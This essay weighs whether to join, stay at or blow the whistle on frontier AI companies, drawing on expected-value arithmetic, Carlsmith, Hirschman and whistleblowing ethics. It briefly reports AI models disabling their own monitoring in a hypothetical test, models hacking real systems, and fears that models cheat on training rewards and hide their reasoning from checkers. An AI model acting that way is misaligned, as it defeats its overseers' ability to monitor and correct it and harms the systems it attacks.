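Suppose a safety researcher has an offer from a frontier AI company. She measures the effects of accepting it in units, each a one-in-a-billion change in the risk of human extinction. One unit is worth eight expected lives if only people alive today count. Her research would lower the risk by 10 units, and the runner-up's by 8. If the company would certainly hire the runner-up in her place, her research makes a difference of only 2 units.

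She then has to account for two side effects. She is fairly well known, so officials and students will trust the company a little more once she works there, and she thinks this misplaced trust raises the risk by 1 unit. The runner-up is unknown, so hiring him wouldn't have that effect. Her research will also make the models more useful, which brings in customers and lets the company train the next model sooner. Suppose this raises the risk by 3 units. The runner-up's research would speed the company up just as much, so if he would certainly take the job if she declined, this effect makes no difference to her choice. That leaves a net benefit of 2 − 1 = 1 unit, or eight lives.

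The answer can change if the company might leave the post empty. If there is a 50% chance of that, she should subtract only half of what the runner-up would have done. Her research then adds 10 − 4 = 6 units, and half of the harm from the speed-up counts against her. The table shows her net effect when the speed-up does 3 units of harm and when it does 12.

| | Runner-up certain to take the job | Even chance that the post stays empty | Post certain to stay empty |
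|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up costs 3 units | +1 | +3.5 | +6 |
| Speed-up costs 12 units | +1 | −1 | −3 |

So unless the company is certain to replace her, the size of the speed-up decides whether she does good or harm. If the odds of replacement are even, the break-even point is 10 units. Nobody knows how to measure the speed-up, and people who disagree about the companies tend to disagree about its size. If replacement is certain, she does good only if her small advantage over the runner-up exceeds the harm from her reputation, so she would do harm by joining if he were as good as she is.

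A positive result doesn't settle the question either, because she might do more good elsewhere. If a non-profit couldn't fill a post without her, and she could lower the risk by 4 units there, that would be better than every case in the table except the one where her effect is +6.

### Safety, capabilities and product jobs

How much an employee speeds up AI development depends largely on the job. 80,000 Hours considers some jobs at frontier companies among the most useful anyone could have, but thinks others might be extremely harmful. It favours safety research, some AI governance work, writing rules for releasing models safely, and security work to prevent model theft.

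Capabilities researchers make models more powerful, and 80,000 Hours thinks those who train larger models on more data and computing power probably speed up AI the most. People who build products contribute less directly, but successful products attract money for the next model. People in sales, recruitment, marketing and design mostly help the company grow. 80,000 Hours advises readers to avoid capabilities and business jobs unless they trust the company's leaders enough to feel very good about helping them succeed.

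One of the people 80,000 Hours consulted defended taking a capabilities job for the experience. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would add only 1/6,000 to the field, while what she learned might later help safety a lot. But a small share of an enormous harm can still be large. If those researchers together raised the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, an equal share would be about 17 in a million, or more than 130,000 expected lives. 80,000 Hours is wary of this defense because people can use it to justify unethical acts, though it doesn't claim that the defense is always wrong.

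Job titles are an imperfect guide to whether work makes AI safer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind that people prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI do what its users want, but it also made chatbots worth selling. The software designer Andy Matuschak (2023), in *Ethics of AI-based invention*, calls the contrast between safety and capabilities "a pervasive and misleading dichotomy". 80,000 Hours agrees that alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals people intend, can speed up AI development, but guesses that much of it lowers the risk on balance.

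Suppose the engineer would maintain the computers on which the safety team tests new models. The people training the next model might use the same computers and, in a busy month, take up most of her time. She should ask the recruiter which team's work would stop if she were ill for a week, and who could move her to another team. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing jobs to try out for other ones.

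### Joining while expecting a catastrophe

In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, to help Anthropic write the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. He took the job even though he thinks Anthropic could help destroy humanity. In a public statement, he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology frontier AI companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. He thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

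Carlsmith also believes that nobody has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe. The most promising plan he knows of is to get lucky, or to have less capable AIs solve the problem while people struggle to check their work and companies and countries compete. He doesn't think the benefits of superintelligence currently justify the danger. The only defence he accepts for trying to build it now is that someone else might do so anyway, which is the older chemist's argument applied to a whole company.

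He joined mainly because of the particular job. He thinks writing such a document is an unprecedented problem and that his background suits him to it. He grants that most of the danger may come from AIs that ignore their instructions, so better instructions wouldn't help much. Writing that a model must not take over the world is much easier than making it obey. But he expects some danger from models that follow badly written instructions, and he thinks the document's content may affect how well models obey it. The document could also make it harder for power-hungry people to misuse AI. After years of writing about AI companies from a distance, he also expects to learn a lot by working in one.

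Carlsmith is less sure about the company as a whole. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a frontier company can set an example for the industry and share convincing evidence of danger. He also feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though this is weak evidence because nobody knows what the company's staff and investors would have done instead. But he doesn't think his decision to work there depends on whether the company does more good than harm. He knows of people doing safety work at institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful, and he thinks they are right to be there.

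He also admits that Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety, and that he is adding to the problem. These employees may come to think alike, and fewer people are left outside to criticise the company. A discussion of *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* includes a similar complaint about 80,000 Hours' career advice. According to the complaint, 80,000 Hours told ethically motivated people that working at AI companies was acceptable, when they might otherwise have accepted an academic's low pay, and this left universities with fewer independent critics of those companies.

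Carlsmith says that a wiser and better coordinated world wouldn't allow any company to do what Anthropic is doing. He can still work there without being inconsistent, just as a soldier can want every country to disband its army but serve while neighbouring countries keep theirs. But the comparison supports him only if refusing alone would make things worse, and he would risk less by refusing to work at Anthropic than a country would by disbanding its army. He accepts that Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race alone, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

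### Will the job corrupt her?

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks people like Carlsmith are fooling themselves. In 2025 she told employees of frontier companies to quit and warned, "You will be corrupted." She grants that joining made some sense when the companies were small, and in 2016 she favoured putting safety people into OpenAI. But she thinks that after ChatGPT showed how valuable the models were, one employee among a thousand could no longer sway a company with investors to satisfy and rivals to beat, and that the company would change the employee instead.

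OpenAI's history gives her some support. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI, but reportedly didn't deliver. It dissolved the team in 2024 after several senior members left. This shows that a safety team can fail to change a company, but not that the team's members were corrupted. The departures suggest that at least some of them weren't.

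When a reader asked what would happen if all the safety-minded employees left at once, Elmore expected almost nothing to change inside the companies. But if these employees matter so little there, they also do little direct harm by staying, so her argument depends on what they could do outside. She thinks the main harm is that people stay silent about the danger when they have signed confidentiality agreements, hope to work at one of the companies, or have friends there. Others replied that people who want government jobs also watch their words, and that experience at an AI company can give a person's warnings more authority.

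Carlsmith arranged to need Anthropic's approval only for writing about his work there, and he says he would have a strong reason to leave if he found he couldn't write as he wanted. An unknown engineer probably couldn't negotiate such terms, but the public would lose less from her silence, since few people were listening to her before.

Some opponents of frontier AI companies tell every software engineer who asks not to work for one, even in a safety job. In their view, most safety work at these companies makes the models easier to sell or gives the companies an excuse to keep building them, while the hardest problems remain unsolved. They add that anyone good enough to get such a job could do useful research elsewhere or help governments prepare to restrain AI.

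Defenders reply that even a tiny contribution to safety could matter a lot. If the companies have a 20% chance of making superintelligence safe, a researcher who raised it to 20.01% would save 800,000 lives in expectation. But if she also made superintelligence arrive sooner, researchers elsewhere would have less time to find a better method, and their chance of success might fall by more than she had raised the companies' chance. The answer again depends on how much she would speed up development, and both sides are mostly guessing about that.

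Pay and status make an applicant's own guess less trustworthy. Suppose the engineer earns $150,000 at the hospital firm, and the AI company offers $400,000, half of it in shares she receives over four years. If she buys a house she can afford only on the new salary, she'll find it much harder to conclude in her second year that the company is dangerous. Her shares would also probably lose value if governments restrained the industry, as Carlsmith hopes they will. 80,000 Hours warns about these "golden handcuffs" and advises people to stay ready to quit and keep friends outside the company. Carlsmith plans to live so that he could leave comfortably even if his shares lost their value.

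A commenter on Elmore's post suspects that almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them, which can't be true of everybody. The commenter suggests that AI employees live well below their salaries, save most of the rest so they can afford to quit, and announce beforehand what would make them leave. The engineer could write down her conditions for leaving before she signs and give the list to a friend outside the industry. Status may be harder to guard against, because savings would help her manage without the salary but wouldn't replace the pleasure of working with people everyone is talking about.

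80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* adds to the pressure by telling people at frontier companies that they have rare influence that may soon disappear. But its co-founder Ben Todd, interviewed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, suggests that people ask when their impact will peak. He argues that there is still time to prepare for that peak on all but the shortest timelines. If he is right, the engineer could live near her father for a year or two, learn skills that safety teams need, and apply again.

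### Does the job break a moral rule?

People who object to these jobs may feel that this arithmetic doesn't matter, because nobody should help a company risk everyone's lives. Scott Alexander takes up this worry in *What Deontological Bars?* and mentions an online poll that asked whether people would become concentration camp guards if they expected to be only 90% as brutal as their average colleague. The prisoners would be slightly better off, yet taking the job seems monstrous. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think that helping the least irresponsible AI company is wrong in the same way.

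Alexander concludes that working for a company that builds frontier AI doesn't break a moral rule. As with Ukraine's army, he asks whether the person would be the one to break a working norm. Tens of thousands of people already work for AI companies, so a norm against supporting them has failed. He also can't find anyone who avoids helping the worst companies because they expect others to avoid helping the best ones. But he notices that the same reasoning would permit someone to take the guard's job. Some people at the companies suspect the campaigners of breaking a rule by courting angry crowds they can't control, and he reaches a similar conclusion about them.

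Alexander's test doesn't account for how the guard's job differs from the researcher's. A camp exists to imprison and kill people, and even a mild guard personally wrongs the prisoners. Anthropic isn't aiming at a catastrophe, and a researcher wrongs nobody by finding a dangerous flaw in a model. On Lepora and Goodin's account, she would therefore be much less complicit than the guard. The company may still be doing wrong. A driver who knowingly took a 10% risk of killing a pedestrian would be acting terribly even if he hoped to miss. But a rule against imposing such risks could forbid a company's leaders to build superintelligence and still allow some people to work for them, just as it would allow the driver's passenger to grab the brake.

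*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply to Alexander by the writer TFD, argues that a rule against such work binds only people who believe the company is likely to cause great harm. The actual likelihood of harm isn't enough, because deontologists care about what people intend. TFD therefore advises critics who think employees underestimate the danger to tell those employees they are mistaken, rather than accuse them of breaking a rule.

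The rule is fair to an honest sceptic, but it rewards ignorance. Carlsmith, who has studied the risk for years and admits that it is large, comes closer to breaking the rule than a colleague who has never thought about the risk. To fix this, the rule would need to require people to find out what they are helping to build. Even then, a threshold deontologist could hold that the job is permissible if enough lives are at stake.

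### When a company drops its promise

Someone might have joined Anthropic because of its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. 80,000 Hours cites the policy as an example of the good a responsible company can do, because it seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies within about a year.

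In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may let less careful rivals overtake it. But rivals existed in 2023 as well. A pledge to pause is most useful when competitors are close and stopping would be expensive, and Anthropic has now excluded that case.

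How much the dropped pledge matters to an employee depends on why she joined. Suppose a saleswoman thinks her work does 10 units of good if the company would stop in time, because she is helping a careful company lead the industry, and 5 units of harm if it wouldn't. If she thinks there is a 60% chance it would stop, she expects her work to do 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 units of good. If the dropped pledge lowers her estimate to 20%, the total becomes 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2, so by her own estimate she is doing harm. A security engineer who protects the models from thieves has less to reconsider, because a stolen model could be dangerous whichever company trained it.

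Carlsmith wrote his statement before the change, and he had never been confident that Anthropic would stop when it should. His reason for working on Claude's instructions still holds. But his belief that Anthropic does more good than harm is harder to maintain, because it relied partly on the company setting a good example, and rivals can copy a weaker policy as easily as a strong one.

An applicant shouldn't base her decision on a promise that the company can cancel on its own. 80,000 Hours recommends looking at what a company has spent or given up for safety, not just what it has said. The engineer could also ask which commitments a law or contract would enforce. If she still relies on a voluntary promise, she should add it to the list she gives her friend, so that she has to reconsider the job if the company drops it.

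### Building on other people's models

Many more people build software on top of AI models than train them. If the engineer stays at the hospital firm, her manager may ask her to add a model that fills cancelled appointments. She would then help spread a technology that she thinks may be dangerous, though much less directly than if she trained the models.

Matuschak faced this problem in 2023, when GPT-4 shocked him and gave him ideas for new reading tools. He wouldn't have felt comfortable making AI more capable, but he wasn't sure whether he could use it in his designs. People in San Francisco told him that he wasn't important enough to affect the pace of AI. He agreed that his direct effect was tiny, but young designers look up to him, startups copy his work, and investors follow those startups. So he decided not to release anything built on AI unless it seemed likely to bring significant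 social benefit, and to avoid hype about anything he did release.

Matuschak also won't work on AI that is likely to put people directly out of work, that could serve as a weapon, or that could cause disastrous accidents. He dislikes that this rules out self-driving cars for now, because so many people die on the roads. But he worries about self-driving cars quickly displacing 2–3% of American workers while AI threatens other jobs too. He might change his mind if, for example, the government taxed the gains and used the money to support the displaced drivers.

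His rule looks too strict here. If self-driving cars would prevent thousands of deaths a year, an engineer might do better to help build them and campaign for the tax. The engineer's refusal would delay the cars very little, but his help would also displace few drivers, so he can't use his small influence to excuse the lost benefits and then ignore it when he weighs the harm.

Matuschak doesn't trust any single moral theory, so he borrows from several. "Love thy neighbour" led him to collect the stories of particular people whom AI has helped or harmed, because he found it too easy to treat them as abstractions. Buddhist ideas about craving help him notice when he likes a project mainly because it would win him approval. Following the American philosopher John Dewey, he aims to give the people a system affects a say in whether he releases it, and he would withdraw it if they decided against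 it. He recognises that learning from mistakes is a poor method when one mistake could be disastrous. He intends to give up AI work if it starts to corrode him morally.

The appointments model is a good place to try this, since the engineer can switch it off if it goes wrong. It might get patients seen weeks earlier, but the booking clerks might lose their jobs. She could show it to the clerks first, try it in one clinic for a month, and ask them which patients it had failed to reach. They may know, for instance, that some old men never answer calls from numbers they don't recognise.

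## What does someone already inside owe the public?

Suppose the engineer's father releases her from her promise and she joins the AI company. In her second year, she finds that a new model switched off its own monitoring in 3 of 200 safety tests, and that the company plans to leave this out of its public safety report. She could say nothing, take her objection to her manager and then to the people above him, refuse to work on the release, go to a regulator or a reporter, or resign.

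The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of such choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who dislike what an organisation is doing can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. He used loyalty to mean an attachment that stops people from leaving at the first disappointment and so gives them time and a motive to complain. Refusing to work on the release falls between exit and voice, since the engineer would keep her job but withdraw her help.

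Hirschman began by asking why Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries were taking their customers. The customers who cared most about good service switched first, so the railways lost the people most likely to complain, while the government covered the lost income. An AI company may be in a similar position when its most worried employees quit. It can replace them within months, and fewer people in its meetings will then ask about those three tests.

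Exit and voice can also strengthen each other, because managers listen more carefully to people who might leave. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and within five days he had his job back. The employees had a great deal of power, though they used it to reinstate their chief executive rather than to make AI safer. A single engineer who threatened to leave over three tests would have very little power.

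Hirschman noticed that people can feel trapped in organisations that can harm everyone. Unlike a customer who stops eating at a bad restaurant, an employee who resigns from an AI company still has to live with its products. She may therefore feel that she has to stay to prevent the worst, and feel it more strongly as the company gets worse. Hirschman was thinking partly of officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in President Johnson's administration, where their colleagues got used to their objections and learned to discount them. An employee has some protection against this if she wrote down her conditions for leaving before she joined.

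### When whistleblowing is a duty

In the early 1980s, the philosopher Richard De George worked out influential conditions for whistleblowing, using the case of the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. He thought an employee may go public if her company's product or policy will do the public serious harm, she has told her immediate superior, and she has then tried the other routes inside the company, up to the board if necessary. She is required to go public only if she also has documents that would convince a reasonable outsider, and good reason to think that speaking out will bring about the necessary change and is worth the risk to her.

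Michael Davis objected in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that these conditions don't fit many of the whistleblowers we admire. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching Challenger the night before it broke apart in 1986. He later told investigators what had happened. Most people think he was right to tell them, even though it was too late to save the seven astronauts.

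Davis based the duty on complicity instead. On his account, an employee must reveal what she has learned through her job if she works for the organisation voluntarily, believes it is doing something seriously wrong, and believes her own work will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks out. These beliefs must be justified and true, but the duty doesn't depend on her having a good chance of success.

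The two accounts give different answers about Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who trained AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. By most reports, he announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought that many people at OpenAI hadn't taken in how much was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but were racing anyway because they trusted no rival to be as careful. He didn't call the safety work fake, but according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he thought it was inadequate to the pressure the companies were under, and that private companies shouldn't make such a decision alone.

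De George's conditions wouldn't have required Coxon to speak. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, which gave him little time to take a complaint to the board. *Scoop*, an Axios interview with Coxon (Mills, 2026), reports that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors but feared that it would. He therefore had no document that exposed a wrong, and one researcher could hardly expect to stop the race. De George might even have asked whether Coxon should have tried harder inside the company first, though Coxon was mostly giving his opinion and didn't need anyone's permission to do so.

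On Davis's account, Coxon probably had a duty, provided he was right that the race is a serious wrong. He took the jobs voluntarily, his own work made the models more powerful, and he knew from that work what his colleagues said privately about extinction. Resigning ended his contribution but didn't undo what he had already built. The weak point is that the duty depends on his being right about the race, which is what he and Anthropic's leaders disagree about.

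Davis's account suits AI companies better in one respect. Hardly any employee can expect to change a company alone, so De George would excuse nearly all of them. But Davis would excuse anyone who merely stumbles on a danger. A cleaner who found a printout of the engineer's three tests would have no duty to mention them, even if telling someone could save lives, because she contributed nothing to the model. It seems better to accept either ground as enough for a duty to speak out. The engineer has the test records and helps to run the tests, so once the board had ignored her, both accounts would support her speaking out.

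De George's internal steps take time. If the company will release the model in ten days and the board meets next month, the engineer can't work her way up one manager at a time. She could instead write to the head of safety and every board member on the same afternoon.

### What the atomic scientists tried

Physicists who worked on the atomic bomb tried several of these options within eight months. Joseph Rotblat joined the project at Los Alamos in 1944 because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Late that year he learned that Germany had abandoned its effort to build one, and he left. By his own account, he agreed not to tell his colleagues the real reason. He asked nobody else to stop, and the work continued. He later wrote that some who stayed were curious to see whether the bomb would work, while others thought it would save American lives or feared for their careers.

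In Chicago, the physicist James Franck chaired a committee of seven scientists who objected through official channels. In a report dated 11 June 1945, they asked the government not to drop the atomic bomb on Japan without warning. They proposed demonstrating it first in a desert or on a barren island, before observers from many countries, because they expected a surprise attack to start a nuclear arms race. Five days later, a panel of four leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, told the government they could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war.

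Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then organised a petition to President Truman, which he and 69 colleagues signed. In the version dated 17 July, they asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels too, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held on to it until 1 August. Truman almost certainly did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

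The Allies did publish surrender terms on 26 July, nine days after the date on Szilard's petition, and Japan rejected them. The petition was still on its way through Groves's office at the time, so Szilard can't be credited with the terms being published.

The scientists had more success after the war, when they could speak openly. They lobbied Congress against a bill that would have given the army a large role in atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress put a civilian commission in charge instead. They didn't get the international control of nuclear weapons that many of them wanted most. Before Hiroshima, a scientist who told the newspapers about the bomb risked prison. AI employees mostly risk money, friends and careers, so they have less excuse for relying entirely on private channels.

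### Protests at AI companies

Some of the first protests at AI companies were about employees' right to protest. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo refused in 2024, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after the press reported on these agreements in May.

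In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that ban criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who go public after other routes fail. OpenAI had already dropped its threat to take away people's shares, so Kokotajlo's refusal and the reporters deserve the credit for that. The letter may have helped with whistleblower bills that legislators introduced the following year, since the bills deal with the same complaints.

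Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, was one of two people who resigned publicly in the same week of February 2026. He posted his letter on 9 February (Entrepreneur, *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* quotes his worry about a "whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. He had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people to let their values govern their actions, and he wanted to study poetry. He didn't name a decision that he wanted Anthropic to reverse, so it's hard to say what would have counted as success.

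Zoë Hitzig's complaint was much more specific. She left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in the New York Times that people had told chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and that companies could use that record to manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands. Altman had argued the week before that the advertisements would help keep ChatGPT free. Neither resignation had any known effect on company policy.

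In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and Nolan later put the number at more than 1,300. They called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Most spoke out without leaving their jobs, and there were too many of them, including senior researchers, for any company to easily dismiss them all as misfits.

Coxon's resignation two months later attracted far more attention than Sharma's or Hitzig's. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ABC11's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have started to vest, which made it harder to accuse him of promoting the company, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns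 with warning about the dangers of AI development*).

Two people who still worked at Anthropic also backed him up, so critics couldn't dismiss the warning as one man's quarrel with his employer. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

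By November the disagreement inside the companies was about whether to release new models at all. In another *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, more than two dozen sources described a dangerous and growing gap between what AI can do and what people can control. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, their two main fears are that training by reward teaches models to cheat and that models increasingly hide their reasoning from the people checking it. Some sources thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and that it might hold back releases even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

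### Did the protests cause the pauses?

Both companies paused some of their training in the summer of 2026. Nolan writes that they did so partly in response to concern expressed in the July letter, while they investigated incidents in which their models had attacked real computer systems. The order of events doesn't show that the letter caused the pauses, because the companies might have paused just as soon and for just as long without it.

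The incidents gave the companies a strong reason to pause, and they would probably have stopped to investigate even if no employees had signed the letter. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Each company said at the time that it was pausing some evaluations while it improved its monitoring. The letter may still have made the later pauses longer or broader, since managers would have found it awkward to ignore so many of their own researchers. But on 28 August OpenAI began training a model much more powerful than Astra, its best public model, so the letter didn't slow the company for long.

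Anthropic's next pause is harder to explain. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he wanted time to improve security and alignment, and would extend the delay if progress was too slow. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him denying that any incident, or any credible concern that one had occurred, prompted the decision.

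If we believe Amodei, we can rule out the explanation that fitted the summer pauses best. Anthropic had planned to start training in November, so it had probably decided on the delay before two of the protests that shortly preceded the announcement. Mills reported employees' fears six days before it, and Shaya Zarkesh, who had led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and quit about three months earlier, published an open letter to former colleagues on 26 November. The employees must have objected privately before Mills's article appeared, and those objections could have played a part. So could METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before, or the company's wish to look responsible after joining the stock market on 19 November. Its share price rose by nearly 16% on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have thought the delay very costly.

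Better evidence would have to come from people who were present when decisions were made, or from a company that took an unusual step soon after its employees asked for that exact step. The closest example in 2026 is OpenAI's decision in September to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, which KTVU attributes to safety concerns that the company's researchers raised.

### Saying it plainly or working quietly

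Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that people who fear a catastrophe should say so plainly and without embarrassment. Many of them tone down their fears when they talk to politicians and discuss nearer problems, such as fake videos, instead. Soares thinks this backfires because listeners notice the embarrassment and conclude that the idea is silly. In his experience, officials took the danger more seriously when he described it as something any sensible person might worry about.

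Coxon made a related accusation in his resignation thread, which appears in Turkish in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound reasonable in the press but admit in private that they are afraid. If he is right, voters and legislators are deciding what to do about AI without knowing what the best-informed people believe. He also urged other researchers to use this moment to demand different conditions rather than stay quiet.

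Plain speaking has risks too. The public can learn from an insider's frightening forecast how worried she is, but not whether she is right, and they may give it too much weight because of where she works. If the forecast proves wrong, they may ignore the next one. Soares's evidence also comes mostly from his own experience, and the officials who agreed to meet him were probably more open to his views than most.

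An employee who works quietly may be able to get a specific change made. She sees plans months before the public does, and her colleagues are more likely to show her a worrying result if they don't expect her to take it to the press. In 1945 Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of War, appealed privately to Truman and had Kyoto removed from the list of atomic bomb targets despite Groves's objections, which was more than any petition had achieved. But Stimson was a cabinet minister, not an ordinary employee, and Nagasaki was added to the list after Kyoto was removed.

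*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that most insiders can judge their own influence. Zarkesh argues that people at Anthropic justify racing by their belief that rivals are less trustworthy, so they have a motive to keep thinking badly of those rivals. A researcher who comes to trust OpenAI more has to feel worse about her own work. Zarkesh saw how far this had affected their own judgement only after leaving, with the help of hundreds of conversations with outsiders. Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with costly decisions, such as delaying its next model and moving many researchers to safety work. Anthropic's leaders could reply that some rivals really are less careful, which Zarkesh's argument doesn't disprove.

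Most employees can be candid about their beliefs and still work quietly inside a company, because those beliefs aren't trade secrets. The engineer can keep the company's designs confidential and still answer truthfully when her father, a student or a senator asks whether she thinks AI might kill everyone. Hubinger did this publicly and went on working. If the engineer plays down her fears to protect her access, she gives up some of the honesty that made it worth having someone like her inside.

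### What the law protects

Ordinary American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. Sayidali and her co-authors point out that this didn't help the people who signed the 2024 letter, because the dangers they feared weren't illegal. Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

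California has gone further than the federal government. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. Employees can report the danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

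But these protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, and they don't cover talking to a reporter. A researcher who designs safety tests is clearly covered, but an engineer who maintains the computers the tests run on might have to argue in court that they are too. A draft bill in Congress could also override part of the state's law. According to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*, the draft, which two House members released in June 2026, would create federal whistleblower protections but block state laws on model development for three years.

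The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who reasonably believe they are reporting a security weakness, a breach of federal law or a company's failure to deal with a specific danger to the public. The last category would include dangers that no law yet forbids. Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still listed it as pending on 5 November. Federal law already protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Now that Anthropic is publicly traded, that protection might extend to an employee who shows that it misled investors about safety.

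The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects workers and contractors who report a breach inside the company or to the authorities. It can also protect them when they go public, for instance if the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. The directive is broader than California's law, but an engineer in San Francisco probably couldn't rely on it.

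So before the engineer copies a test record or calls a reporter, she should talk to a lawyer who doesn't work for the company. She can then report the three tests in writing, ask the company to include them in its safety report, and keep a note of whom she told and when. If the company refuses, she has good reason to go to the attorney general. Whether she stays or quits, she shouldn't help write a report that she knows will mislead its readers.

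## Should private life and long-term plans change?

Whichever job the engineer chooses, she still has to decide whether to keep paying into her pension, whether to marry, and how to spend her free time. People faced similar choices after 1945, when they learned that a single bomb could destroy a city. In *On Living in an Atomic Age* (1948), the Christian writer C. S. Lewis advised them to live as they would have lived when plague came to London almost every year, or as they were already living with cancer and car crashes. He argued that everyone was going to die anyway, and that scientists had only added one more way for it to happen. If the bomb came, he wanted people to be "doing sensible and human things", such as teaching, bathing the children or playing darts with friends.

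Lewis expected readers to object that the bomb might end civilisation as well as their own lives. He answered that all life will end anyway when the stars burn out, so the bomb could only bring the end forward. One reader replied online, surely rightly, that dying out thousands or millions of times sooner makes a considerable difference. Almost everyone who is untroubled by the eventual death of the sun would still be troubled by the death of their children. Lewis partly admitted this when he said that passengers on a sinking ship would still care to hear that the boiler might blow up.

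Lewis's comparison with the plague also supports his argument less than he wanted. The outbreak of 1563 killed roughly a fifth of London's people, and many who could afford to leave the city did. They changed their lives because they could do something about the danger. Most of Lewis's readers could do very little about the bomb, so worrying would have made them unhappy without making anyone safer. The engineer may be able to do more about AI.

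Mowshowitz makes an exception for people like her in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023). He thinks the threat of nuclear war shouldn't radically change anyone's life unless their actions affect that threat, in which case they should work out what would do the most good. But this work needn't take up her whole week, just as the physicists who lobbied Congress in 1946 could still care for their children.

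Lewis also had advice for people with influence. He thought humanity's survival was worth having only if we could get it by "honourable and merciful means", and that a determination to survive at all costs was more likely than anything else to destroy us. Lewis's belief in another world made it easier for him to put survival second, but Yudkowsky and Christiano reached similar conclusions without it.

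### Borrowing from the future

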